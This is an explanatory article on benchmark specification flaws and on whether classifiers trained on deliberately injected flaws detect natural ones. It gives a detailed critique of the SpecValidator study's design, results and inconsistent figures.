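# Classifiers trained on injected specification flaws: whether they detect natural ones, and how to test it

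## What specification flaws are and why classifiers are trained on injected ones

A specification flaw is a fault in the description of a benchmark task, or a mismatch between the description and the grading, that leaves the required answer undetermined or wrong. Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, to measure AI models. A flawed task distorts the measurement because a model can fail it after doing everything the description required. Finding such tasks by hand is slow, so some researchers train a model, called a classifier, to label tasks as flawed or sound. Training requires labelled examples of both. Labelled flaws are scarce, so researchers make their own by injecting flaws into descriptions they believe are sound. A classifier trained this way may not find natural flaws, which benchmark authors introduce by accident.

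### The parts of a benchmark item

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with a layout typical of coding benchmarks. Each problem has a description (the function's name and inputs, and a short text on what it should do), a reference solution, and an average of 7.7 unit tests. A unit test runs the submitted code on a chosen input and checks the result. An answer counts as correct if it passes all the tests. A model's pass rate is the share of problems it solves this way, written as pass@1 when the model has one attempt per problem.

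Benchmarks differ in how much of this the solver sees. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The solver receives the report and the project's code but not the tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) released MBPP, a set of 974 short problems written by crowdworkers, with a standard prompt that includes all three test cases for the problem. A vague sentence does less harm in MBPP, because the visible tests may settle what it means.

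The HumanEval problem `incr_list` is an example of a sound specification. Its description reads "Return list with elements incremented by 1", followed by two worked examples, the first of which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. Any two competent programmers would write functions that behave alike. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) gives a flawed version that omits the examples and says the elements are "incremented by a number". Functions that add 1, add 2, or take the amount as a second input all fit this text, but the original tests accept only the function that adds 1.

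### The main kinds of flaw

Wu and colleagues define three kinds of flaw using sets. Let R be the requirements in the description, H the set of all programs that satisfy R, and H\* the set of correct programs, meaning those that pass the tests or meet the author's intent. In a sound item, the two sets are the same. An item is ambiguous if H contains programs outside H\*. It has a missing requirement if adding some unstated requirement to R would shrink H to H\*, so every such item is also ambiguous. It is contradictory if H is empty. A contradictory version of `incr_list` keeps the words "incremented by 1" but adds an example in which [1, 2, 3] becomes [3, 4, 5].

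*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi et al., 2025) uses the same three kinds of flaw, ambiguity, incompleteness and contradiction, with definitions from the study of software requirements. Ambiguity comes from wording that allows several readings, and incompleteness comes from leaving something out. The paper derives an example of each flaw from an MBPP problem that asks for a function to "get the n smallest items from a dataset". Removing "the n smallest" makes the request incomplete. Rewording it as "select the smallest of a data group" makes it ambiguous, since the answer could be one item or several. Adding "but return one item only" to the end of the original makes it contradict itself.

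Two more kinds of flaw involve the grading. In the first, the tests are stricter than the task description. One SWE-bench task describes a bug in which the library scikit-learn ignores an option. A solution passes only if it issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers chose in a discussion the solver cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't name, and another whose tests check the repair of three bugs when the description covers only one.

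In the second, the text is misleading because it specifies a wrong answer. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, found an example in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis. One task's instruction asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters. The grading script looks for the drugs' ordinary names, so a solver who follows the instruction fails.

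The distinction between a missing requirement and an overly strict test is partly a matter of choice. In both cases H contains programs that the tests reject, and the label depends on whether one would repair the description or the tests. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI filed tasks whose tests check unstated functionality under "wide tests". Its later audit of a successor benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, calls the same category "underspecified prompts". That audit also counts tests too weak to catch wrong answers. Weak tests are a benchmark defect, but they are not specification flaws in the sense used here, because the description can still be perfectly clear.

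### What the description alone can reveal

A reader can find some flaws from the task description alone, without tests. These include contradictions between a sentence and a worked example, and obvious omissions. For example, MBPP contains the request "Filter a dictionary based on values", which gives no condition to filter by. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) lists this request among the natural flaws that its classifier, SpecValidator, flagged.

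The descriptions in the `get_annotation` and SMILES tasks, by contrast, read as complete requests, and their faults appear only when someone compares them with the tests. A missing requirement may or may not be noticeable from the description alone. Tu and colleagues describe a bioinformatics task that asks for the correlation between gene length and mean expression, where the reference solution first filters the genes by a rule that the instruction neither states nor hints at.

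A classifier that reads only descriptions has no evidence about flaws of this sort. It may still flag some by association, if they tend to occur with short or informal texts. These flaws can make up a large share of a benchmark's flaws. OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the part of SWE-bench that had passed an earlier human screening, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In roughly nine out of ten of the flawed problems, the tests enforced details or functions that the description had left out. This share is probably lower in benchmarks that haven't been screened, because the screening had already removed many descriptions that were vague on their face.

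### Why natural flaws are costly to label

To label an item properly, a reviewer has to read the description, work out what it permits, and compare that with the tests, the reference solution, and often the surrounding code. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 items, with three separate labels for each, or more than 5,000 judgements in total. The later audits used five or six engineers per problem.

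Even experts can miss these flaws. Tu and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors find the hidden choices in their own solution self-evident because they already know the solution. Outside experts can overlook such choices too. Expert reviewers passed one task whose reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions.

Flawed examples are also in short supply. HumanEval has 164 items, so even if a third were flawed, a perfect review would yield only about 55 examples. Wu and colleagues considered an existing set of 164 hand-made flawed problems too small for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and judged creating such data by hand at scale "prohibitively expensive".

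### The injection recipe and its two assumptions

Injection avoids this cost by creating the flaw and the label together:

1. Take an original description, the source item.
2. Apply an injection operator, which is one rule for altering a description, such as deleting a numeric bound or replacing a precise verb with a vague one.
3. Label the altered version flawed and the original clean.

A language model usually does the rewriting. Larbi and colleagues used GPT-4, Wu and colleagues used Google's Gemini, and Akli and colleagues used GPT-5-mini. For example, one MBPP problem calls for a matrix to be sorted "in ascending order according to the sum of its rows". Removing "in ascending order" turns it into a training example of a missing requirement. Akli and colleagues applied three types of alteration to about 2,200 source items and produced 6,573 altered ones. Besides being cheap, the method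 produces altered versions that share the original's topic and most of its wording, so a classifier cannot tell the two apart by subject matter.

One assumption behind the labels is that the source item was sound. Nobody has checked this; the item is presumed clean because nobody altered it. The assumption is doubtful for MBPP. Austin and colleagues noticed that some of its questions lacked detail or were ambiguous, such as a request to count "the number of squares in a rectangle", and they produced a hand-verified set of 426 problems. Of 100 problems that appear in both sets, 56 had their text changed, and the share that the largest model solved rose from 63% to 79% with the edited versions. Some edits changed only the tests, and not every edit repaired a flaw, so these figures do not give the number of unsound originals, but they make a number close to zero implausible. Akli and colleagues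 themselves concede that some MBPP descriptions were under-specified before any alteration. Such an item enters the training data labelled "clean" despite its natural flaw, and it trains the classifier to ignore the kind of flaw it is supposed to find.

The other assumption is that the alteration produced a real flaw. Python sorts in ascending order by default, so most programmers would write the same function with or without the deleted words. A HumanEval problem is a clearer case. It calls for a number to be inserted between every two consecutive elements of a list, and the altered version from Akli and colleagues says only that the number goes "into" the list. But the altered version keeps the worked example, in which [1, 2, 3] with the number 4 becomes [1, 4, 2, 4, 3], so the correct answer is still determined. Akli and colleagues also inject typing errors, such as "ascdcending", that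 do not change the meaning. Their scheme counts these as defects, but they are not specification flaws as defined above.

Human review catches some faulty injections. Five researchers reviewed the descriptions that Larbi and colleagues had altered and judged that 93% contained the intended flaw and 85% resembled something a user might write. The team then repaired the rest by hand. Many injected flaws also seem to make problems harder to solve, since GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the original HumanEval problems but 45.1% of the versions with a missing requirement. These pass rates are averages, however, and cannot show why GPT-4 still solved a particular altered problem. The description may have lost nothing essential, or the model may have filled the gap from memory or with a good guess.

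### Where the practice comes from

The idea is older than language models. In mutation testing, software engineers plant small faults in a working program, for instance by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", and count how many of the faulty versions, called mutants, their test suite catches. Larbi and colleagues applied the method to task descriptions, altering those in HumanEval and MBPP to measure how well code-writing models cope with unclear requests. Wu and colleagues used altered problems to train models to ask a clarifying question before writing code. SpecValidator uses the same kind of data to train a classifier.

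A model trained on planted faults can adapt to the way they were planted, which a test suite cannot do when the faults are used only to measure it.

### How to count a classifier's successes and errors

A confusion matrix is a table that sorts a classifier's results into four groups. The counts below are invented for illustration. A flagged item is one the classifier marks as flawed.

| | Truly flawed | Truly sound | Total |
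|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are flawed, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of flawed items that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are flawed, 80 of 170, or about 47%.

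Precision follows from the other three. With prevalence p, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, runs on 500 flawed and 500 sound items. It flags 400 of the flawed items and 50 of the sound ones, so its precision rises to 89%. Sets of injected flaws are often balanced like this because researchers decide how many altered items to include. Akli and colleagues, for example, trained on equal numbers of original and altered descriptions. Precision on such a set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a benchmark where flaws are rarer, even if the classifier's recall and false-positive rate are the same on both.

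A classifier's performance on injected flaws may not predict its performance on natural ones. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over only if the classifier scores natural flaws like injected ones, and sound items in the new benchmark like the presumed-clean items from training. These conditions can fail because of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it later meets. A high score on held-out injected flaws has two possible explanations. The classifier may have learned to recognise that a description leaves its answer open, or it may have learned the traces that a particular rewriting model leaves on a particular benchmark. Only the first would help it detect natural flaws.

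## The SpecValidator study: design, results and what its tables support

Akli and colleagues first measured how well SpecValidator labelled descriptions with injected flaws that they had held out of training, then ran it on unaltered benchmark descriptions to see whether it would find natural flaws. SpecValidator did well on the injected flaws, and human reviewers confirmed that it had found some natural ones. The paper also makes a broader argument based on how often code-writing models fail on the flagged items, but its tables do not support that argument.

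### The source items and the three alterations

The study uses the 2,193 descriptions in HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench has 1,055 competitive-programming problems with long statements, explicit numerical limits, and sample inputs and outputs. GPT-5-mini rewrote each description in up to three ways, producing 6,573 altered versions. This is six short of the maximum because a few descriptions had nothing suitable to change.

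One alteration makes the wording vaguer by swapping precise terms for broader ones, weakening verbs, renaming functions and their inputs, or dropping type annotations. For example, the HumanEval function `intersperse(numbers, delimeter)`, which inserts a number between neighbouring elements of a list, becomes `place_between(items, filler)`, with an instruction to put a value "between neighboring entries of the sequence".

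Another kind of alteration removes one constraint, such as a numeric bound, a sorting rule or the required behaviour in an edge case. For example, in a LiveCodeBench problem, a "k-avoiding" array is a set of distinct positive integers in which no pair sums to k, and the task is to find the smallest possible sum of such an array with n elements. The altered version drops the words "distinct positive".

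The last adds typing and formatting noise, such as misspellings, broken brackets or disturbed indentation. In the noisy version of `intersperse`, `List[int]` becomes `List[int)` and "delimeter" becomes "delimter". (The original spelling is already a mistake, in an item that carries the label "clean".)

Only the removal of a constraint is meant to create a specification flaw. The vaguer wording, like the noise, often leaves the meaning intact. For example, the vague version of the MBPP problem about sorting a matrix by the sum of its rows says to "arrange" the matrix by the "total" of its rows, which means the same thing.

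Removing a constraint doesn't always create a flaw either. The altered k-avoiding problem keeps its samples, one of which gives 18 as the answer for n = 5 and k = 4. If repeated numbers were allowed, five ones would give a sum of 5. If negative numbers were allowed, there would be no smallest sum. A solver who checks the samples can therefore recover both deleted words.

### How Akli and colleagues checked the alterations

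A second language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored every altered version on two yes-or-no criteria. Compliance meant the text had changed in the intended way, which for constraint removal meant exactly one requirement was missing. Naturalness meant the result read like something a real user could write. Vague wording and noise scored at least 0.98 for compliance and 0.96 for naturalness on every benchmark. Constraint removal scored lower, with compliance of 0.89 on HumanEval, 0.88 on MBPP and 0.85 on LiveCodeBench, and naturalness of 0.81, 0.82 and 0.61 respectively.

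The compliance scores imply that in roughly 290 of the 2,189 constraint removals, the judge did not find exactly one missing requirement. These items stayed in the dataset, labelled "under-specified". The naturalness score of 0.61 means that the judge rated about 410 of the 1,055 LiveCodeBench versions unnatural. Akli and colleagues attribute this to unusually terse problem statements, and a classifier could learn to detect terseness instead of the missing constraint.

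Three researchers also reviewed 100 altered versions by hand and rated 97% of them as compliant and 86% as natural. They drew about 11 from each combination of benchmark and alteration, which is too few to say much about the weakest combination.

Neither review asked whether the altered text still determined the answer. Pass rates give some indirect evidence on that. The study ran ten code-writing models, from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on the original and altered descriptions and left the tests unchanged. Averaging the ten models' pass rates gives these figures:

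| Benchmark | Original | Constraint removed | Vague wording | Noise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HumanEval | 73.1% | 61.4% | 66.0% | 72.1% |
| MBPP | 45.6% | 37.7% | 43.2% | 45.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 24.4% | 23.5% | 24.2% | 24.0% |

Solvers score about 12 percentage points lower on HumanEval and 8 lower on MBPP when a constraint is removed, so many of those alterations probably took away something solvers needed. The drop for vague wording on HumanEval is harder to interpret, because a solution that uses the new function name fails, however good it is, if an unchanged test calls the function by its original name.

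On LiveCodeBench, removing a constraint lowers scores by about one point. Akli and colleagues attribute this small drop to the samples, which often still encode the deleted constraint, as in the k-avoiding problem. If they are right, some training labels are wrong, because a description whose samples still determine the answer has no specification flaw. LiveCodeBench supplies nearly half of the constraint removals, so SpecValidator may have been trained on hundreds of sound descriptions labeled as flawed.

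### The classifier and how LoRA trains it

SpecValidator starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open-weight code model with 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a description, without the tests or the reference solution, and labels it clean, vague, under-specified or noisy.

Akli and colleagues trained it with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model without changing its existing weights. A language model stores much of what it has learned in large matrices of numbers. The method's original paper, *LoRA* (2021), keeps each such matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

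W = W₀ + BA.

W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only B and A. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, full fine-tuning would adjust a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 32,000. SpecValidator uses rank 16 and applies the correction only in the model's attention layers, which control how the model combines information from different parts of a text. As a result, training changes 0.14% of the parameters.

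The study compared LoRA with a linear probe and full fine-tuning. The linear probe freezes the model and trains only a final layer, which uses the model's internal representation of a text to assign one of the four labels. Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights.

### Results on injected flaws

The main scores are F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and the study averaged it over the four labels. The MCC measures the correlation between predicted and true labels, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing.

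| Classifier | F1 | MCC |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini, no examples | 0.469 | 0.281 |
| GPT-5-mini, four examples | 0.462 | 0.276 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no examples | 0.518 | 0.359 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, four examples | 0.557 | 0.412 |
| Linear probe | 0.748 | 0.665 |
| SpecValidator (LoRA) | 0.804 | 0.745 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.788 | 0.722 |

Akli and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning scored lower than LoRA because it overfitted a small dataset. But the gap is small, and each score averages only two training runs. In experiments on other tasks, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, but did worse when restricted to the attention layers. SpecValidator uses that restricted form, so a better-tuned version might score a little higher.

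The linear probe, a frozen model with one trained layer on top, reaches 0.748, so most of what separates the four labels was present in the model's representation before any training on injected flaws. That is unsurprising for typing errors and broken brackets, which are visible in the text, but a removed constraint leaves no visible mark. Akli and colleagues report that SpecValidator most often confuses clean and under-specified descriptions. In their plots of the model's internal representations, these two groups overlap, while the vague and noisy descriptions form separate clusters.

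SpecValidator is thus weakest at the distinction that matters most for natural flaws, and an average over four labels doesn't show how well it makes that distinction. The published figures allow a rough estimate. The average recall is 0.805, so the four recalls add up to 3.22. SpecValidator labelled 373 of 456 originals clean, a recall of 0.82 for that label, which leaves about 2.40 for the other three. If it recognised 90% of the vague items and 90% of the noisy ones, it recognised only about 60% of the constraint removals. The 90% is an assumption, and the two published figures may not describe exactly the same test set, but recall for removed constraints seems likely to be well below 0.8.

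### The comparison with prompted models

GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 scored poorly compared with SpecValidator. Akli and colleagues describe GPT-5-mini's score as barely above chance, which is too harsh because the model labelled 46% of items correctly, while random guessing among four equally common labels would get 25%.

SpecValidator also has an advantage in the comparison that has little to do with finding flaws. It learned the labelling scheme from thousands of examples, while the prompted models had a one-line definition of each label and at most four examples. A prompted model is marked wrong if it calls the "arrange a given matrix" version clean, although that request is as clear as the original. It is also marked wrong if it calls "Filter a dictionary based on values" under-specified, because the answer key labels that unaltered original as clean. Some of the errors counted against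 prompted models are therefore mistakes in the answer key. The comparison shows that a small trained model reproduces the injection labels better than a larger prompted one, but not that it is better at detecting unclear tasks.

Both prompted models date from 2025 and are now well behind the leading ones. No rerun of the comparison with current models seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether a current model with a careful prompt would still lose to SpecValidator. The closest newer evidence is from *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which tests a different task: whether language models ask useful questions about ambiguous requirements before they write code. Its results, published in July, show that models still struggle to identify missing information and that stronger reasoning does not consistently help. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that prompted models tend to call most requirements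 ambiguous, with a precision of around 50%, but the models it names, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, are older than the ones SpecValidator beat.

### What SpecValidator flagged among the originals

To look for natural flaws, Akli and colleagues ran SpecValidator on 456 original descriptions and counted every label other than "clean" as a flag. It flagged 83 of them (18.2%): none of the 40 from HumanEval, 33 of the 197 from MBPP and 50 of the 219 from LiveCodeBench. The rate alone does not show how many of these flags are natural flaws and how many are false alarms.

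Three researchers then independently reviewed the 33 flagged MBPP descriptions and confirmed 24 of them (72.7%) as under-specified. One includes the instruction "Find the peak element in the given array" but doesn't specify whether a peak is the largest element or any element larger than its neighbours, or whether the function should return the element or its position. Nobody injected this flaw, and SpecValidator was trained only on injected ones. This is the study's best evidence that such training can carry over to natural flaws.

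Some MBPP descriptions were unclear from the start, as Austin and colleagues noted. If reviewers would have called half of all MBPP descriptions under-specified, 24 out of 33 is only a moderate improvement on choosing descriptions at random. A review of unflagged descriptions would have provided that comparison and an estimate of recall, but the study reports no such review.

The paper's introduction states the result more strongly: "correctly identifying 72% of the real unseen descriptions as defective". The 72% is a share of the MBPP items that SpecValidator flagged. The 24 confirmed items are 12% of the 197 MBPP descriptions it checked.

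The researchers did not inspect the 50 flagged LiveCodeBench descriptions, because of their length and complexity. These are 60% of all the flags, and the only evidence that they are flawed is solver failure.

### Whether solvers fail on the flagged items

Akli and colleagues argue that the flagged descriptions must be defective because code models cannot solve them. They describe "near-zero Pass@1 across all ten models" and give failure rates of 90.9% on MBPP and 98.0% on LiveCodeBench. The results for individual models are far from zero:

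| Model | MBPP, flagged (of 33) | MBPP, all | LiveCodeBench, flagged (of 50) | LiveCodeBench, all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeLlama-7B | 9 (27.3%) | 33.3% | 5 (10%) | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 13 (39.4%) | 44.1% | 9 (18%) | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18 (54.5%) | 50.1% | 11 (22%) | 20.5% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 10 (30.3%) | 42.1% | 1 (2%) | 6.8% |
| Codestral-22B | 13 (39.4%) | 47.6% | 9 (18%) | 23.0% |
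| CodeLlama-34B | 8 (24.2%) | 37.9% | 7 (14%) | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 12 (36.4%) | 47.0% | 7 (14%) | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 13 (39.4%) | 51.6% | 14 (28%) | 32.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14 (42.4%) | 49.7% | 23 (46%) | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 (54.5%) | 53.0% | 35 (70%) | 51.1% |
| All ten | 128 of 330 (38.8%) | 45.6% | 121 of 500 (24.2%) | 24.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35 of the 50 flagged LiveCodeBench problems, a much better rate than it managed on the benchmark as a whole.

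The 90.9% and 98.0% are the shares of items that at least one of the ten models failed, which are 30 of the 33 MBPP items and 49 of the 50 LiveCodeBench items. The paper's other figures fit this reading. It reports that an average of 6.7 models failed each of these MBPP items and 7.7 failed each of these LiveCodeBench items. The ten models had 202 failures on MBPP and 379 on LiveCodeBench, and 202 / 30 = 6.7 and 379 / 49 = 7.7. The percentages cannot be the shares of items that all ten models failed, because Claude Sonnet 4 alone solved more than half of each set.

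Almost any set of problems would have a high failure rate on this measure, because an item counts as failed if even one weak model fails it. StarCoder2-15B alone fails 93.2% of all LiveCodeBench problems, so a random sample of them would have a failure rate of at least about 93%. On MBPP, CodeLlama-7B alone fails 66.7%, and including the other nine models would raise that rate.

A fairer test compares the average pass rate on flagged items with the average for the whole benchmark. On MBPP, the average is 38.8% for flagged items and 45.6% overall, and eight of the ten models do worse on the flagged items. The 6.8-point gap is close to the 7.9-point drop from removing a constraint on the same benchmark, roughly as expected if most of the flagged descriptions lacked something.

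But the gap rests on only 33 problems. The ten models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, so the 330 results contain much less information than 330 independent trials would. If the share of models that solve a problem has a standard deviation of 0.4 across problems, which is plausible for a benchmark with many very easy and many very hard items, the average over 33 problems has a standard error of 0.4 / √33, or about 7 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, and so could difficulty, if the flagged problems were harder as well as vaguer.

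Solver results on MBPP are noisy in other ways. When Austin and colleagues compared their original and hand-edited problems, they found 38 that a model solved in one version but not the other, and nine of these had the same text and tests in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4 solves 95.7% of HumanEval but only 53.0% of MBPP, although Akli and colleagues rate MBPP as the easier benchmark. One possible reason is that they left the test cases out of the prompt, though they do not say whether they did. Without the test cases, a solver may have to guess the function's name or the order of its inputs, and would fail many clear descriptions along with the unclear ones. Solver failure therefore adds little to the human review of the MBPP flags.

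The LiveCodeBench pass rates give no evidence that the flags are correct. The average is 24.2% on flagged items and 24.4% overall, and five of the ten models do better on the flagged ones. This doesn't prove the flags wrong. Deliberately removing a constraint from LiveCodeBench descriptions lowers the average pass rate by only about one point, so pass rates could hardly reveal real flaws in 50 items. Checking the flags would require reading the 50 descriptions.

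### Figures that do not reconcile

Several of the paper's figures conflict. The most important conflict concerns the 456 originals that Akli and colleagues describe as the clean part of their test data. They set aside 10% of the data for testing, in proportion to the labels, which should give about 219 of the 2,193 originals, but 456 is 21%. They trained the classifier twice with different random seeds. If each seed also produced its own split, pooling the two test sets would give about 438 originals, not 456. If some of the 456 came from the training data, SpecValidator had already learned to call those descriptions clean before it was tested on them.

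The paper also describes the data as equal numbers of original and altered descriptions, 8,766 in total. But that total equals 2,193 originals plus 6,573 altered versions, a ratio of about one to three. Only the four labels are balanced, with about 2,190 items each. Three-quarters of SpecValidator's training data therefore carried a flaw label, which may have made it more likely to flag descriptions as flawed.

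The last, smaller conflict is that one passage divides the 83 flags into 75 under-specified and 8 vague, while the next passage and a table describe all 83 as under-specified.

The paper links to a public replication package on GitHub. A list of the items in each split, with SpecValidator's label for each item, would resolve all three conflicts. None of these conflicts affects the 24 MBPP descriptions that the reviewers confirmed, which show that a classifier trained only on injected flaws found some natural ones.

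## How injected flaws differ from natural ones

Injected data and a real benchmark can differ in four ways. Let x be the text of a description and y its label, with y = 1 for flawed and y = 0 for sound. The expression p(x | y = 1) is then the probability of meeting the text x among flawed descriptions. The table gives the notation and an example for each difference:

| What can differ | Notation | Example |
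|---|---|---|
| What flawed items look like | p(x \| y = 1) | An injected flaw lacks the words "in ascending order". A natural one never mentioned a case that its author overlooked. |
| What sound items look like | p(x \| y = 0) | The sound training items are human text. A new benchmark's sound items may be text that a language model drafted. |
| How common flaws are | p(y) | 75% of the training items carry a flaw label, against perhaps 15% of a benchmark. |
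| What the label means | p(y \| x) | "Filter a dictionary based on values" counts as clean in training because nobody altered it. A reviewer calls it flawed. |

These overlap, since Bayes' rule gives p(y | x) once the other three are known. The label's meaning has its own row because a change in the labeling rule has a different cause from a change in the texts and can't be fixed by collecting more text.

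### What flawed descriptions look like

To create each under-specified item in SpecValidator's training data, Akli and colleagues had GPT-5-mini delete one constraint that the source item's author had written. Many natural omissions are requirements that the author never thought to write down, so deleting text cannot reproduce them directly.

MBPP problem 294 is an example. It asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, floating-point numbers and strings. According to Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, the tests show that the author wanted the largest integer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that return the largest number of either type. Both readings fit the text. Richter and Papadakis list 12 such MBPP problems that they found by hand: four ambiguous, five incomplete and three contradictory. SpecValidator's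 training data has no operator for contradictions, so it had no labelled examples of the last kind. (The list is not a random sample, so it doesn't show how common contradictions are.)

In longer documents, a flaw may not be in any one sentence. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) studies the documents that define how devices exchange messages. In these documents, a formal grammar defines which messages are valid, and prose explains how the receiver should handle them. The grammar usually permits more combinations than the prose covers. Every sentence can be correct while the document gives no clear instruction for some valid message. A reader finds the gap only by thinking of that message.

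Natural flaws also often come in groups. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Ambig-SWE* that real software tasks often have several gaps that depend on one another, such as which file to change, which design to choose and which constraints to respect. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, then compared the shortened reports with ones that human annotators had marked as under-specified. The natural reports had more code snippets, error messages, steps for reproducing the bug, links and unfinished sentences, while GPT-4o's were mostly short, tidy summaries. A classifier trained on those summaries could learn that a report without code is flawed, and then pass a natural report that has plenty of code but never states the desired behaviour.

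Fault injection for neural networks has a similar limitation. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) points out that tools such as DeepCrime apply one operator per mutant, while real faults often combine mistakes in data preparation, architecture and training settings. Akli and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts may also contain mixed defects that fit none of their categories.

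Other natural flaws are differences between what the text specifies and what the intended solution does. *TestJack* (2026) audited DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose prompts were written from scratch and reviewed. It counts a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt doesn't state it and most models that pass the official tests skip it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 prompts (25.7%) are under-specified. In one task, every audited solution passed the official tests but behaved differently from the reference solution, because the prompt doesn't fully define a property called `is_following_end`. A one-sentence definition and an example would fix this. An injection operator could create the same flaw by deleting that definition, but only if the prompt had included it.

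Missing requirements are hard to detect even when they are injected, because a deletion leaves no visible mark. To flag one, a classifier has to predict what a complete description of the task would contain and notice that something is missing. Training can teach general patterns, such as that sorting problems usually name an order. It is much less likely to teach requirements specific to one task, like the unstated one in the example from Tu and colleagues, where the reference solution drops two samples.

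### What sound descriptions look like

In SpecValidator's training data, every description labelled clean is original benchmark text, and GPT-5-mini rewrote every description labelled flawed. Whether GPT-5-mini rewrote a description therefore predicts its label perfectly, and a classifier can learn signs of the rewriting instead of the flaw. These signs could include punctuation habits, a more regular layout, or shorter text where a constraint was removed.

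Such a shortcut would cause different errors on different benchmarks. If people wrote all of a benchmark's descriptions, its natural flaws lack the traces of GPT-5-mini, and the classifier would miss them. If a language model drafted or polished the descriptions, those without flaws may carry those traces, and the classifier would wrongly flag them. A classifier that relies on length could also make this second error on a benchmark where descriptions are short but complete.

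It is unknown whether SpecValidator relies on shortcuts of this kind. Reviewers confirmed 24 of the natural flaws it flagged in MBPP. GPT-5-mini had not modified those descriptions, so at least some of SpecValidator's flags are not responses to GPT-5-mini's style. They could still be responses to length, because MBPP descriptions are short and a vague one-line request is often even shorter.

Prompted models seem less exposed to this problem because they were not trained on the labelled pairs. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave six models either a full bug report or its GPT-4o summary and recorded whether the model asked for more information. The two kinds of text differ greatly in language and detail, yet four of the six models scored no higher than 69% accuracy with any of three prompts, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 89%. A classifier fine-tuned on thousands of such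 pairs would probably separate them easily, but its accuracy could come from the difference in style.

### What the label means

In the injected data, y = 1 means that somebody altered the text, whereas in a benchmark audit it means that the description has a specification flaw. When the rest of the description makes up for a deletion, the injected label is still 1 even though the deletion caused no flaw.

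This may happen often on LiveCodeBench, where removing a constraint lowered pass rates far less than on HumanEval or MBPP. Akli and colleagues write that no model's score there moved by more than 2.0 points, but in their results GPT-5-mini fell from 52.5% to 48.5%, so some of the deletions probably removed something that a strong solver could use.

Richter and Papadakis found the same contrast with other models and different sets of injected flaws. On 182 LiveCodeBench problems, under-specified versions lowered the pass rates of three models by 2.3 to 2.9 points. On MBPP, which has no worked examples in its descriptions, incomplete versions lowered them by 40.6 to 43.8 points. They also counted the problems on which a model's ten attempts all behaved alike and all failed, which suggests that the model misread the problem the same way each time. Depending on the model and the kind of flaw,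 injection multiplied this count by 1.45 to 5.53 on MBPP and by 0.92 to 1.00 on LiveCodeBench. Like Akli and colleagues, they say the worked examples partly made up for what the text lost.

Surrounding prose can have the same effect. In *VClare*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) injected vagueness, contradictions and omissions into specifications for Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. One specification describes a circuit that rotates 100 bits to the left or right. A two-bit input, `ena`, controls it: 01 rotates right, 10 rotates left, and the other two codes do nothing. The incomplete version says that `ena` controls whether and in which direction to rotate, but omits the codes. Nothing else in the short text supplies them, so this is a real specification flaw. If the rotator were part of a larger design, the description of the part that sends `ena` might well repeat the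 codes, in which case the same deletion would do no harm.

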